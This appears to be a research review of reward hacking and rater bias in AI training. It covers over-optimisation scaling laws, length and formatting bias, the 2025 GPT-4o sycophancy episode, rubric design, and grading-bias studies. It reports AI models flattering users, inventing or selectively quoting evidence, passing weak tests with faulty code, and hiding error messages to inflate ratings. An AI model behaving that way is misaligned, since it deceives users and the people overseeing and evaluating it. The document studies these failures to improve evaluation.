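Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. They needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the raters' place. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a system against the smaller models and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-*n* selection, it followed the formula

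$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's original answers. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 10 for 60,000. The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly it erodes, so the score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then tested up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held.

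Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of the smaller model's score would then raise the gold score by a fixed fraction of a point, $1/(1+b^2)$ in the notation above, so the gold score could never fall. It did fall, so such noise alone can't explain the result. They mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even where more words no longer help.

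Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also expected fresh ratings of the system's new answers to slow the decline. But if the raters overvalue length, their new ratings will have the same bias.

The experiment can't measure that bias, because the gold model stands in for the raters. A drop in its score represents answers that raters would like less, whereas biased raters may like answers more as they get worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. The error they studied is in addition to any error by the raters.

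Later experiments found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

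More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from independent normal rewards, much like the best-of-*n* model above, and prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Optimising further helps only while the data can support it. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best gain they could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is only about 40% higher at 300,000 than at 600.

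Aouad and colleagues saw much the same pattern after reversing about a third of the labels with noise that didn't consistently favour any visible feature. If the wrong labels all favoured longer answers, collecting more labels would only teach the reward model the bias more accurately.

### Length and formatting after training

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the improvement in reward during training comes from length alone. It groups answers by length and measures how much the reward rose within each group. On questions from WebGPT, a dataset with human ratings, average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the reward gain occurred among answers of similar length. That share was 27% in a dataset of conversations with synthetic preferences and 53% in a dataset that used votes on answers to technical questions as ratings,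 though answers in the latter were already close to the maximum length.

The 2% figure is fragile because answers before and after the WebGPT training hardly overlapped in length. With gentler training, which kept the system closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%, and length still accounted for most of the gain.

Next, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length, regardless of accuracy. On WebGPT, AI judges simulating human preferences chose this system's answers over the untrained system's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

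The judges may also have favored longer answers, but that can't explain the whole result. Answers from the system trained on the length rule averaged only 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the system before that training gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the original system discouraged padding and led to more descriptive answers.

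The researchers also tried to stop answers from getting longer. Some penalties made training fail, and wherever training worked, answers still ended up longer than at the start. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

A reward model can learn a bias that raters show only rarely. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with 71,600 comparisons and removed those containing the format they wanted to test. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format, and measured the effect on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting.

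| Added pairs, as a share of the original data | Chose the version with the format, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lists, 0.7% | 51% | 77.5% |
| Bold type, 0.7% | 57.5% | 88% |

The 0.7% amounts to about 500 comparisons. In a real dataset, 500 biased choices would probably have less effect, because the planted pairs all favored the same formatting and the researchers had removed examples that might have counteracted them. The result shows how easily a reward model picks up a clean formatting signal, but not how strong that signal is in ordinary ratings.

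Training on these reward models increased the formatting further. The effect was strongest when the system kept producing new answers for the reward model to score, since it could then keep finding answers that scored highly. Even the reward model trained without the planted pairs increased the use of bold type and lists in a system that already tended to use them.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the bias by training a reward model to produce separate scores for quality and formatting, then using only the quality score. Its preference for bold type fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on a benchmark. Deleting every pair with these formats worked less well, because it removed 57% of the data. Both methods target formats the developer already knows about, so the reward model would still give higher scores for any other visible feature that raters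 overvalue.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

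Automated evaluations of the new version of the model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results, released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

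The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained partly to please them will also do well on those measures. The expert testers applied a standard that was not part of the new training signal, and some of them noticed a problem.

The episode is weaker evidence about raters who follow a rubric, because part of the feedback came from users, and nobody had asked them to judge accuracy or given them criteria. A thumbs-up may mean only that someone enjoyed the answer. Rewriting a rubric for paid raters would not have changed the user ratings, although OpenAI could have given those ratings less weight. OpenAI also did not publish figures that separate the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes, and it described its explanation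 as an early assessment.

### Did training teach models to mislead people?

The experiments on length and formatting used AI models to judge the results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested whether people become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave a language model a long story, a question and two possible answers, and asked it to choose one and argue for it. They trained one version of the model with a general reward model, built from users' votes on which chatbot answered better, and another with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments.

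They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to decide which answer was correct. Each had access to the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but had only three minutes per question. A correct decision earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In a separate programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. In training, the program-writing model's reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

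| Setting | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly changed the models' actual accuracy, but evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the share accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed. With the general reward model, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

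The 2026 ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes that ordinary training produced this behaviour. Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna, who ran its experiments, found that the original code had cut each story to about 480 tokens during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. The model being trained therefore often had too little information to determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it. In Fluri and Chandna's reruns, the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

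Fluri and Chandna then repeated the training for stories with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the system reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Fluri and Chandna made several changes at once, so they also ran a version that kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the large improvement required the full story. But this version showed no reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose. So missing text alone can't explain the original decline, although elsewhere they attribute the reward hacking entirely to it. The model or the prompting must also have mattered, and they didn't test those separately.

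Fluri and Chandna did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected system's wrong answers more convincing. They also did not retrain with the reward model built for this task or rerun the programming experiment, where they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. According to Fluri and Chandna, the original paper's first author defended the missing story by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

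The human results still show that people with little time approved more wrong answers after this training. They are much weaker evidence that a competent developer's training would have the same effect, because such a developer would normally let the system read the story. Fluri and Chandna accept the general risk and agree that optimising for user feedback has caused such problems in real products, but they are doubtful about ordinary training on ratings from paid annotators.

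### Raters who see only part of the work

The reward models in that experiment were not given the story, and the evaluators had no time to read all of it. Both could therefore reward a wrong answer that sounded right, even without a preference for polished arguments. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a rater has sound values but sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by how good she expects it to be.

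In one example, an AI system installs software for a user and can hide error messages. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the rater sees an error message, she gives the work 0. If she sees none, she may think there is a 60% chance that the installation succeeded and give it 0.6. A system that fails and hides the message therefore scores 0.6 instead of 0, so training on her ratings favours hiding it.

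More generally, if $G(s)$ is the true value of what happened and $o$ is what the rater saw, her rating reflects

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = E_B[G \mid o]$$

where $B$ is her belief about what she didn't see. Lang and colleagues show that, even with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the system with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. If that system isn't also the best by true value, it must have at least one of two faults. It may lead the rater to overestimate its work more than the best system would, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may give up some real value to make good work look good, which they call overjustification. A system that fills its logs with unnecessary detail to reassure the user is an example of overjustification.

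Both faults can occur in the long ibuprofen answer. The repeated disclaimers waste the patient's time but reassure the rater, and the false sentence about meals is in a part she only skimmed. Suppose a true claim is worth 1 point to the patient and a false one subtracts 5. If the rater assumes that 95% of the claims she hasn't checked are true, each one raises her estimate of the answer's value by $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 5 = 0.70$. At the error rate Niwa and colleagues found, about one in five, each claim is actually worth $0.80 \times 1 - 0.20 \times 5 = -0.20$ on average. She has no preference for length itself, but because she overestimates the accuracy of unchecked claims, she would reward every addition even though it makes the answer worse on average.

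The rater in the installation example would therefore be less impressed by a missing error message if she knew that the system often hid failures. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears for a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how the system behaves, but they call that case unrealistic. They also show that a developer who knows what raters believe can sometimes infer what they value from their ratings, though in other cases the ratings don't contain enough information.

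Telling the ibuprofen rater to take errors more seriously would not be enough. If she doubled the penalty for a false claim to 10 points, each unchecked claim would still add $0.95 - 0.50 = 0.45$ to her expected value, while its true average value would fall to $0.80 - 2.00 = -1.20$.

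## What a change of criteria can repair in principle

A rater can misgrade an answer because she gives the wrong weight to what she sees, or because what she sees doesn't reveal which answer is better. Changing the rubric's weights can fix the first problem but not the second. A developer can estimate which problem is larger before rewriting the rubric.

### The lens model of judgement

In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. People can't observe the thing they want to know, the target, so they infer it from cues. Hammond, Tucker and others gave the idea its statistical form in 1964. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates it with physicians who judge from biopsy slides how serious a patient's cancer is. The cues are the slide's characteristics,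 and the target is how many months the patient survives. For AI answers, the cues could be length, headings and the number of topics covered, and the target could be a pharmacist's score.

The method fits two linear regressions to the same cues, one predicting the target and the other predicting the rater's scores. The lens model equation combines them:

$$r = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

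- $r$ is the correlation between the rater's scores and the target, which measures the validity of her scores.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the target and its prediction from the cues. It measures how much the cues reveal.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the rater's scores and their prediction from the cues. It measures how consistently she applies her own weights.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two predictions. It is 1 if her weights are in the right proportions.
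- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if she notices something relevant that isn't among the cues, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum misses.

In the best-of-*n* model, the rater could see quality directly, so $R_e$ and $R_s$ were both 1, and her bias towards length lowered only $G$.

A low $r$ alone doesn't show what went wrong. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 slides, and their ratings correlated at −0.001 with survival. The slides may have contained little information about survival, or the pathologists may have given the wrong weight to what they saw.

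### Which repair helps most

Suppose $R_e = 0.7$, $R_s = 0.9$, $G = 0.6$ and $C = 0.1$. The first term is $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.378$ and the second is 0.031, so $r$ is about 0.41. If a revised rubric raises $G$ to 0.9, $r$ rises to about 0.60.

These figures could come from a rater who sees two uncorrelated cues, coverage of the relevant topics, which correlates at 0.7 with the target, and polish, which is uncorrelated with it. On a standardised scale, the rater gives coverage a weight of 0.54 and polish 0.72. To reach a $G$ of 0.9, she would need weights of about 0.81 and 0.39, so a revision can help a great deal even if she still gives some credit for polish.

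| Change | $r$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Perfect consistency ($R_s = 1$) | 0.42 |
| Better weights ($G = 0.9$) | 0.60 |
| Perfect weights and perfect consistency | 0.70 |
| More revealing cues ($R_e = 0.9$), same poor weights | 0.51 |
| More revealing cues and better weights (both 0.9) | 0.75 |

Perfect consistency adds almost nothing here, because the rater would be applying poor weights more reliably. It can even lower $r$. If $C$ were 0.5, perhaps because she is a nurse who recognises bad advice that none of the cues capture, $r$ would start at 0.53. Making her follow her weights on the listed cues exactly would reduce it to 0.42, because the second term is zero when $R_s$ is 1.

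Reweighting the same cues can't raise $R_e$, because $R_e$ depends on the cues and the target, not the rater. Even with perfect weights and consistency, $r$ reaches only 0.70. A more flexible formula might do a little better, for example by giving credit for length up to 150 words and none after that, but no formula can recover information that the cues don't contain. The ibuprofen rater can't tell from the headings whether the sentence about meals is true, so an accuracy criterion helps only if she can check that sentence.

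To estimate these quantities, a developer needs a few hundred answers with the raters' scores, a pharmacist's scores and measurements of the visible features. If $G$ is low and $R_e$ is high, new weights are worth trying. If $R_e$ is low, the money is better spent on giving raters sources and more time to check answers, or on hiring raters who know the subject. The developer should estimate $R_e$ on answers that the regression didn't use, because a regression with many cues will otherwise make the cues look more informative than they are.

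Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 judgement tasks. The averages were 0.81 for $G$, 0.80 for $R_s$, 0.79 for $R_e$ and 0.05 for $C$. Putting these into the lens model equation gives an $r$ of about 0.53, close to the actual average of 0.55. Setting any one of $G$, $R_s$ or $R_e$ to 1 would raise $r$ to about 0.65, so the averages give no reason to assume that bad weights are the main problem.

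Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people matched the right weights less well when there were more than three cues, with an average $G$ of 0.71 compared with 0.88 for two or three. That is a reason to be careful with long lists of criteria if raters have to combine them in their heads. Learning the correct answer after each case, or seeing a description of their own weights, had no detectable benefit. People improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the target, and a rubric with good weights gives raters this kind of information. However, the improvement was in the product $GR_s$, and Karelaia and Hogarth don't report a similar effect on $r$. Most of the tasks were also laboratory exercises with a few given cues, which makes them easier than reading a 300-word answer.

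People new to a task tend to follow cues that stand out over cues that predict the target, according to research cited in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026). Headings stand out, so new raters may need explicit weights more than experienced raters do. Scholten and colleagues also criticise the equation for treating a person's weights as fixed while she learns. If a rater reads carefully in the morning and skims in the afternoon, the equation would give a single set of weights that describes neither way of reading.

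### When the graded party responds

The lens model treats the answers as fixed. If a writer or a system in training responds to the criteria only by adding headings, headings become a weaker indicator of quality, so $R_e$ falls. A developer who estimated $R_e$ from old answers would overestimate it for the new ones.

Economists study this as the principal–agent problem, in which one party sets rewards for another whose work it can't fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the problem of specifying rewards for AI closely related. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills on the test.

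In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only one of them. If the measurement is exact, their formula for the best reward per unit of measured work reduces to

$$v_1 - d\,v_2$$

where $v_1$ is the value of one more unit of measured work, $v_2$ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and $d$ is how many units of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose covering one more topic is worth 1 to the patient, checking one more claim is worth 1.5, and each extra topic displaces 0.6 of a check. The best reward for a topic is then $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, although the topic itself is worth 1. If it displaces 0.8 of a check, the best reward is −0.2, a small penalty. Random measurement error moves the best reward closer to zero.

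Sometimes the best policy is to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality the customer can measure but whose attention to detail she can't. They assume that a job done without attention to detail is worthless, and that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and divide his effort as the customer asks. A bonus for punctuality would draw all his effort to punctuality, so a fixed fee is better.

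An evaluator can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. If raters can't score accuracy reliably, reducing the credit for disclaimers and extra topics may protect accuracy better than adding a criterion for it.

The argument depends on competition between the tasks. A human writer who spends an hour on formatting has an hour less for research, but an AI model can add headings with almost no extra computation. The tasks can still compete if the answer has a length limit, or if the developer limits how far training may move the system from its original behaviour. If headings displace nothing, $d$ is zero, and they should get whatever credit they are worth to the reader. Something other than the rubric must also push the system towards accuracy, such as its earlier training or another reward signal. Otherwise, removing the credit for headings will not make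 its answers more accurate.

### When some weighting can work

An evaluator can do more by changing the criteria when the same effort improves several visible features. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which raises both marks. The teacher sees only the two marks and chooses how to weight them.

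The same reasoning applies to a writer of medical answers whose raters see two features, specific detail and links to sources. Research improves both features. Padding adds only detail, and piling on irrelevant links adds only links. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the points of detail and links that an hour of research produces, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the points that an hour of padding and an hour of link-piling produce, some weighting makes research the writer's best choice exactly when

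$$\frac{a_1}{g_1} + \frac{a_2}{g_2} \ge 1$$

Suppose an hour of research adds 2 points to each of two features, and each feature has a trick that adds 3 points per hour to that feature alone. A trick is then the quickest way to improve either feature, but some weighting of the two still rewards research more than either trick, because the ratios of research's gain to the trick's gain sum to $2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3$, which is more than 1. If research adds only 1 point to each feature, the sum is $2/3$ and no weighting works.

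| Research yields | Weights (detail, links) | Score per hour of research | Padding | Links | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | padding |
| 2 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | research |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | padding |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | either trick |

Assume a rubric scores detail and links, and a writer can add either three units of detail per hour by padding or three links per hour without doing research. If an hour of research yields two units of detail and two links, a rubric that puts 80% of the weight on detail rewards padding over research, and any weight on detail between one third and two thirds fixes this. If an hour of research yields only one of each, the writer can produce the same features with 20 minutes of padding and 20 minutes of adding links. That leaves 20 minutes to add more of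 either, so no choice of weights makes research the higher-scoring use of time.

A more complicated formula wouldn't fix the second case. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any scoring rule that never lowers the score for a higher feature value can induce the desired effort, then a weighted sum can too. Penalizing detail or links doesn't help either, because the two tricks can produce exactly what an hour of research would have produced, so both would get the same score.

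Adding even an imperfect feature can help. If each feature has its own trick, a third feature adds a third ratio to the sum. When research yields 1 and 1, the first two ratios add up to two thirds, so some weighting works if an hour of research achieves at least a third as much on the new feature as an hour of faking. A spot check by a pharmacist might qualify, if it's hard to pass without research.

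A trick that works on several features at once is more damaging. Suppose the writer can invent both detailed claims and sources for them, and an hour of this yields 2.5 points of each feature. An hour of research, which yields 2 points of each, then scores lower under every weighting, though under some weightings it could have beaten padding and irrelevant links. AI systems can easily produce convincing inventions, so a developer should look for this trick first, which requires someone to open the links.

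Hiding the weights is unreliable because people can infer them from the decisions they see, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, and a system in training gets a score for every answer it tries. Their model also assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort improves each feature, and that the writer responds as well as possible. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by allowing more general costs of effort and people who don't fully understand the rule used to judge them. In AI training, nobody knows in advance how much each kind of effort will improve each feature. A developer can investigate this by having someone try to raise the score without improving the answer and recording how long it takes.

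### Optimising an incomplete rubric

No rubric lists everything that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such omissions make optimisation harmful. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person can list only some of these attributes, and an AI system raises a score based on that list as far as it can.

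If the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the list ends at its minimum. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the system can give up some of it and use the resources to raise a listed one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Only revenue and engagement are on the list. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7, and nothing can fall below zero (the starting values and the floor are invented):

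| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete list is good at first and bad later, even though both listed attributes are worth having. But if all four attributes had started at 3, fully optimising the list would have raised the total value to the person from 12 to 14.1.

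Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on unlimited harm, in which true value falls below any given level, requires two conditions. First, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

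The second condition holds for some omissions in a medical rubric but not others. Leaving out brevity may make the answers tedious, but if the rubric leaves out the truth of added claims, a single false sentence could put a patient in hospital. A developer who can't list every criterion should therefore start with those whose omission could do the most harm, even if that harm is rare.

The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, whereas real training stops well short of it. Because everything in the model has some value to the person, the theorem covers rubrics that omit something valuable, but not worthless features that raters reward by mistake or sound criteria that graders misapply.

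### Revising the list between rounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the list of attributes, change it, or switch the system off. This alone doesn't guarantee any improvement, because a careless system could destroy a great deal of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. In the worst case, the person does best to switch it off immediately.

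A better result is possible if the system is assumed to be efficient, meaning that it reduces a missing attribute only as much as needed to raise a listed one. The person should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra value per unit of resources used. In the example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes with 0.07, so the original list is right at first. By the time all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and raising the score on that list further brings no gain. For small enough steps, a higher score on a well-chosen list guarantees higher true value. The person can repeat this with new lists until the most sensitive missing attribute is as sensitive as every listed one.

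This supports revising a rubric between rounds of training, and suggests removing criteria as well as adding them. Once nearly every answer covers the essential topics, continuing to reward coverage may encourage padding, and that weight could be moved to a quality the answers still lack.

The guarantee requires small steps, and a round of training can be a large one. In the example, the developer sees a gain of 4 if she checks when the listed attributes have reached 5, but no gain is left if she waits until they reach 7. Training may also be inefficient, because it can damage an answer without improving anything on the list. The person in the model can switch the system off but can't restore an earlier state, whereas a developer who saved the previous version can go back to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

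The hardest assumption to meet is that the person revising the rubric sees everything that matters, including what she left out of it, and knows how much each attribute is worth. Suppose the rubric for ibuprofen answers omits accuracy and the developer looks only at the scores and a few answers. She sees wider coverage and better explanations, and nothing prompts her to add accuracy. If she overvalues length, she may even revise the rubric to reward more detail. To choose the next criterion well, she needs a pharmacist to check answers from the latest round for faults that the current rubric doesn't cover.

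## Revising rubrics for human graders

A formula applies whatever weights a developer gives it, but people given a new rubric may keep grading as they did before, or may interpret the criteria to fit the grade they already have in mind. Researchers have studied this in teachers, students, crowdworkers and people who rate employees. The results depend a great deal on what the rubric is supposed to make graders ignore.

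### Two names on the same piece of writing

Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, tested whether a rubric can stop graders from responding to something irrelevant. He randomly assigned 1,549 American teachers to read one of two versions of a short handwritten piece, supposedly by a second-grade boy writing about his weekend. The versions were identical except for the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one.

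Quinn (2021) explains in the magazine *Education Next* that each teacher graded the piece twice. They first used a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no description of the levels. Then they moved to a new screen, from which they could not go back, and used a rubric with four levels: the writer fails to recount an event, attempts to recount one, recounts it with some detail, or gives a well-elaborated account.

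| Share of teachers choosing | "Dashawn" version | "Connor" version | Gap in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At grade level or above | 30.6% | 35.3% | 4.7 | 0 to 9 |
| Some detail or better | 36.4% | 37.0% | 0.6 | −4 to 5 |

Quinn adjusted the percentages for differences between the teachers. The intervals, calculated from those percentages, are approximate and assume that half the teachers saw each version. Quinn reports that the gap is statistically significant on the grade-level scale but not on the rubric.

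The rubric gap is close to zero, but its interval still includes a gap as large as the one on the vague scale. Testing whether the rubric reduced bias requires comparing the two gaps, which differ by 4.1 points. The same teachers gave both ratings, so the uncertainty in this difference depends on how strongly the ratings were correlated. By the same rough calculation, a 95% interval for the difference would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.6. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the rubric reduced bias than finding bias on only one scale suggests.

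If the reduction is real, something other than the defined levels may have caused it. The teachers always used the rubric second, after they had committed to a grade. The rubric also had four levels while the vague scale had seven, a difference that Quinn acknowledges could have affected how much bias he detected. Reibel (2022), in *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance in Standards-Based Grading*, cites research suggesting that a scale with fewer levels can reduce bias by itself. And the rubric covered only how well the boy recounted an event, while a teacher judging his grade level could also consider spelling, grammar or creativity.

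In exploratory analyses, the gap among white teachers was 8 points on the vague scale and 0.6 on the rubric. Among women, it was about 7 points on the vague scale and 3 on the rubric, and the gap on the rubric was not statistically significant. Quinn found no link between the size of the gap and teachers' racial attitudes, measured by a reaction-time test and direct questions. A school therefore couldn't have used those measures to identify the teachers who most needed a rubric.

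This is an unusually clean reliance test. The two versions differ only in a name, so the grades should be the same, and we don't need an expert to know that. It doesn't test validity, because nobody established what grade the piece deserved. Even if the teachers had treated both boys equally, they might have been too harsh on both.

### Why length is harder to exclude than a name

A rater who ignores length or detail might lose information about the writing, unlike a teacher who ignores the brother's name. To give these features the right amount of credit, the rater has to read the extra material and judge whether it is useful and true.

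Quinn's rubric shows how a revision could help with one feature and do harm with another. Its top two levels credit writing that has "some detail" or is "well-elaborated". If someone padded the boy's story with a few empty sentences, teachers might reward the padding more on the rubric than on the vague scale. Quinn didn't test this, so anyone who uses his result as an argument against length bias should test it.

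In Reibel's dissertation, teachers graded an essay with a rubric that described levels of mastery. Reibel varied the student's implied race and a profile with background information. He found no racial bias, but he did find signs that the teachers' expectations influenced their grading. Past performance falls somewhere between a name and length, because it helps predict how well a student will write but shouldn't affect the grade for a particular essay. That may make it harder to set aside than a name. Because all the teachers had a rubric, the results can't show whether expectations would have mattered more without one.

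A bias that doesn't appear in grades can still affect decisions the rubric doesn't cover. *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?* reports preliminary findings from a 2025 experiment in which 631 French teachers graded an essay, with or without a rubric, and recommended an academic track for the student. Grades didn't differ between students with North African names and those with French names, but teachers discriminated against students with North African names when recommending a track and judging their potential, even though the students' performance was identical. Because no gap in grades appeared, the experiment offers little evidence about whether a rubric can remove one.

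### A polished essay that didn't answer the question

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested polished writing, a feature that usually does go with quality. They wrote two essays in response to a question about the history and effects of economic globalisation and how information technology had sped up outsourcing. The polished essay was well written but described globalisation only broadly and did not fully answer any part of the question. The correct essay answered every part and cited sources, but the researchers planted 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure in it.

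Four groups of students each graded one of these essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Two groups were mostly graduate students in education, many of them fairly new teachers, and the other two were mostly business and marketing students. The rubric gave only 10 of the 100 points to writing mechanics.

| Raters | Essay | Mean without rubric | Mean with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
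| Education (71) | polished | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Education (108) | correct | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Business (85) | polished | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Business (72) | correct | 73.1 | 59.2 |

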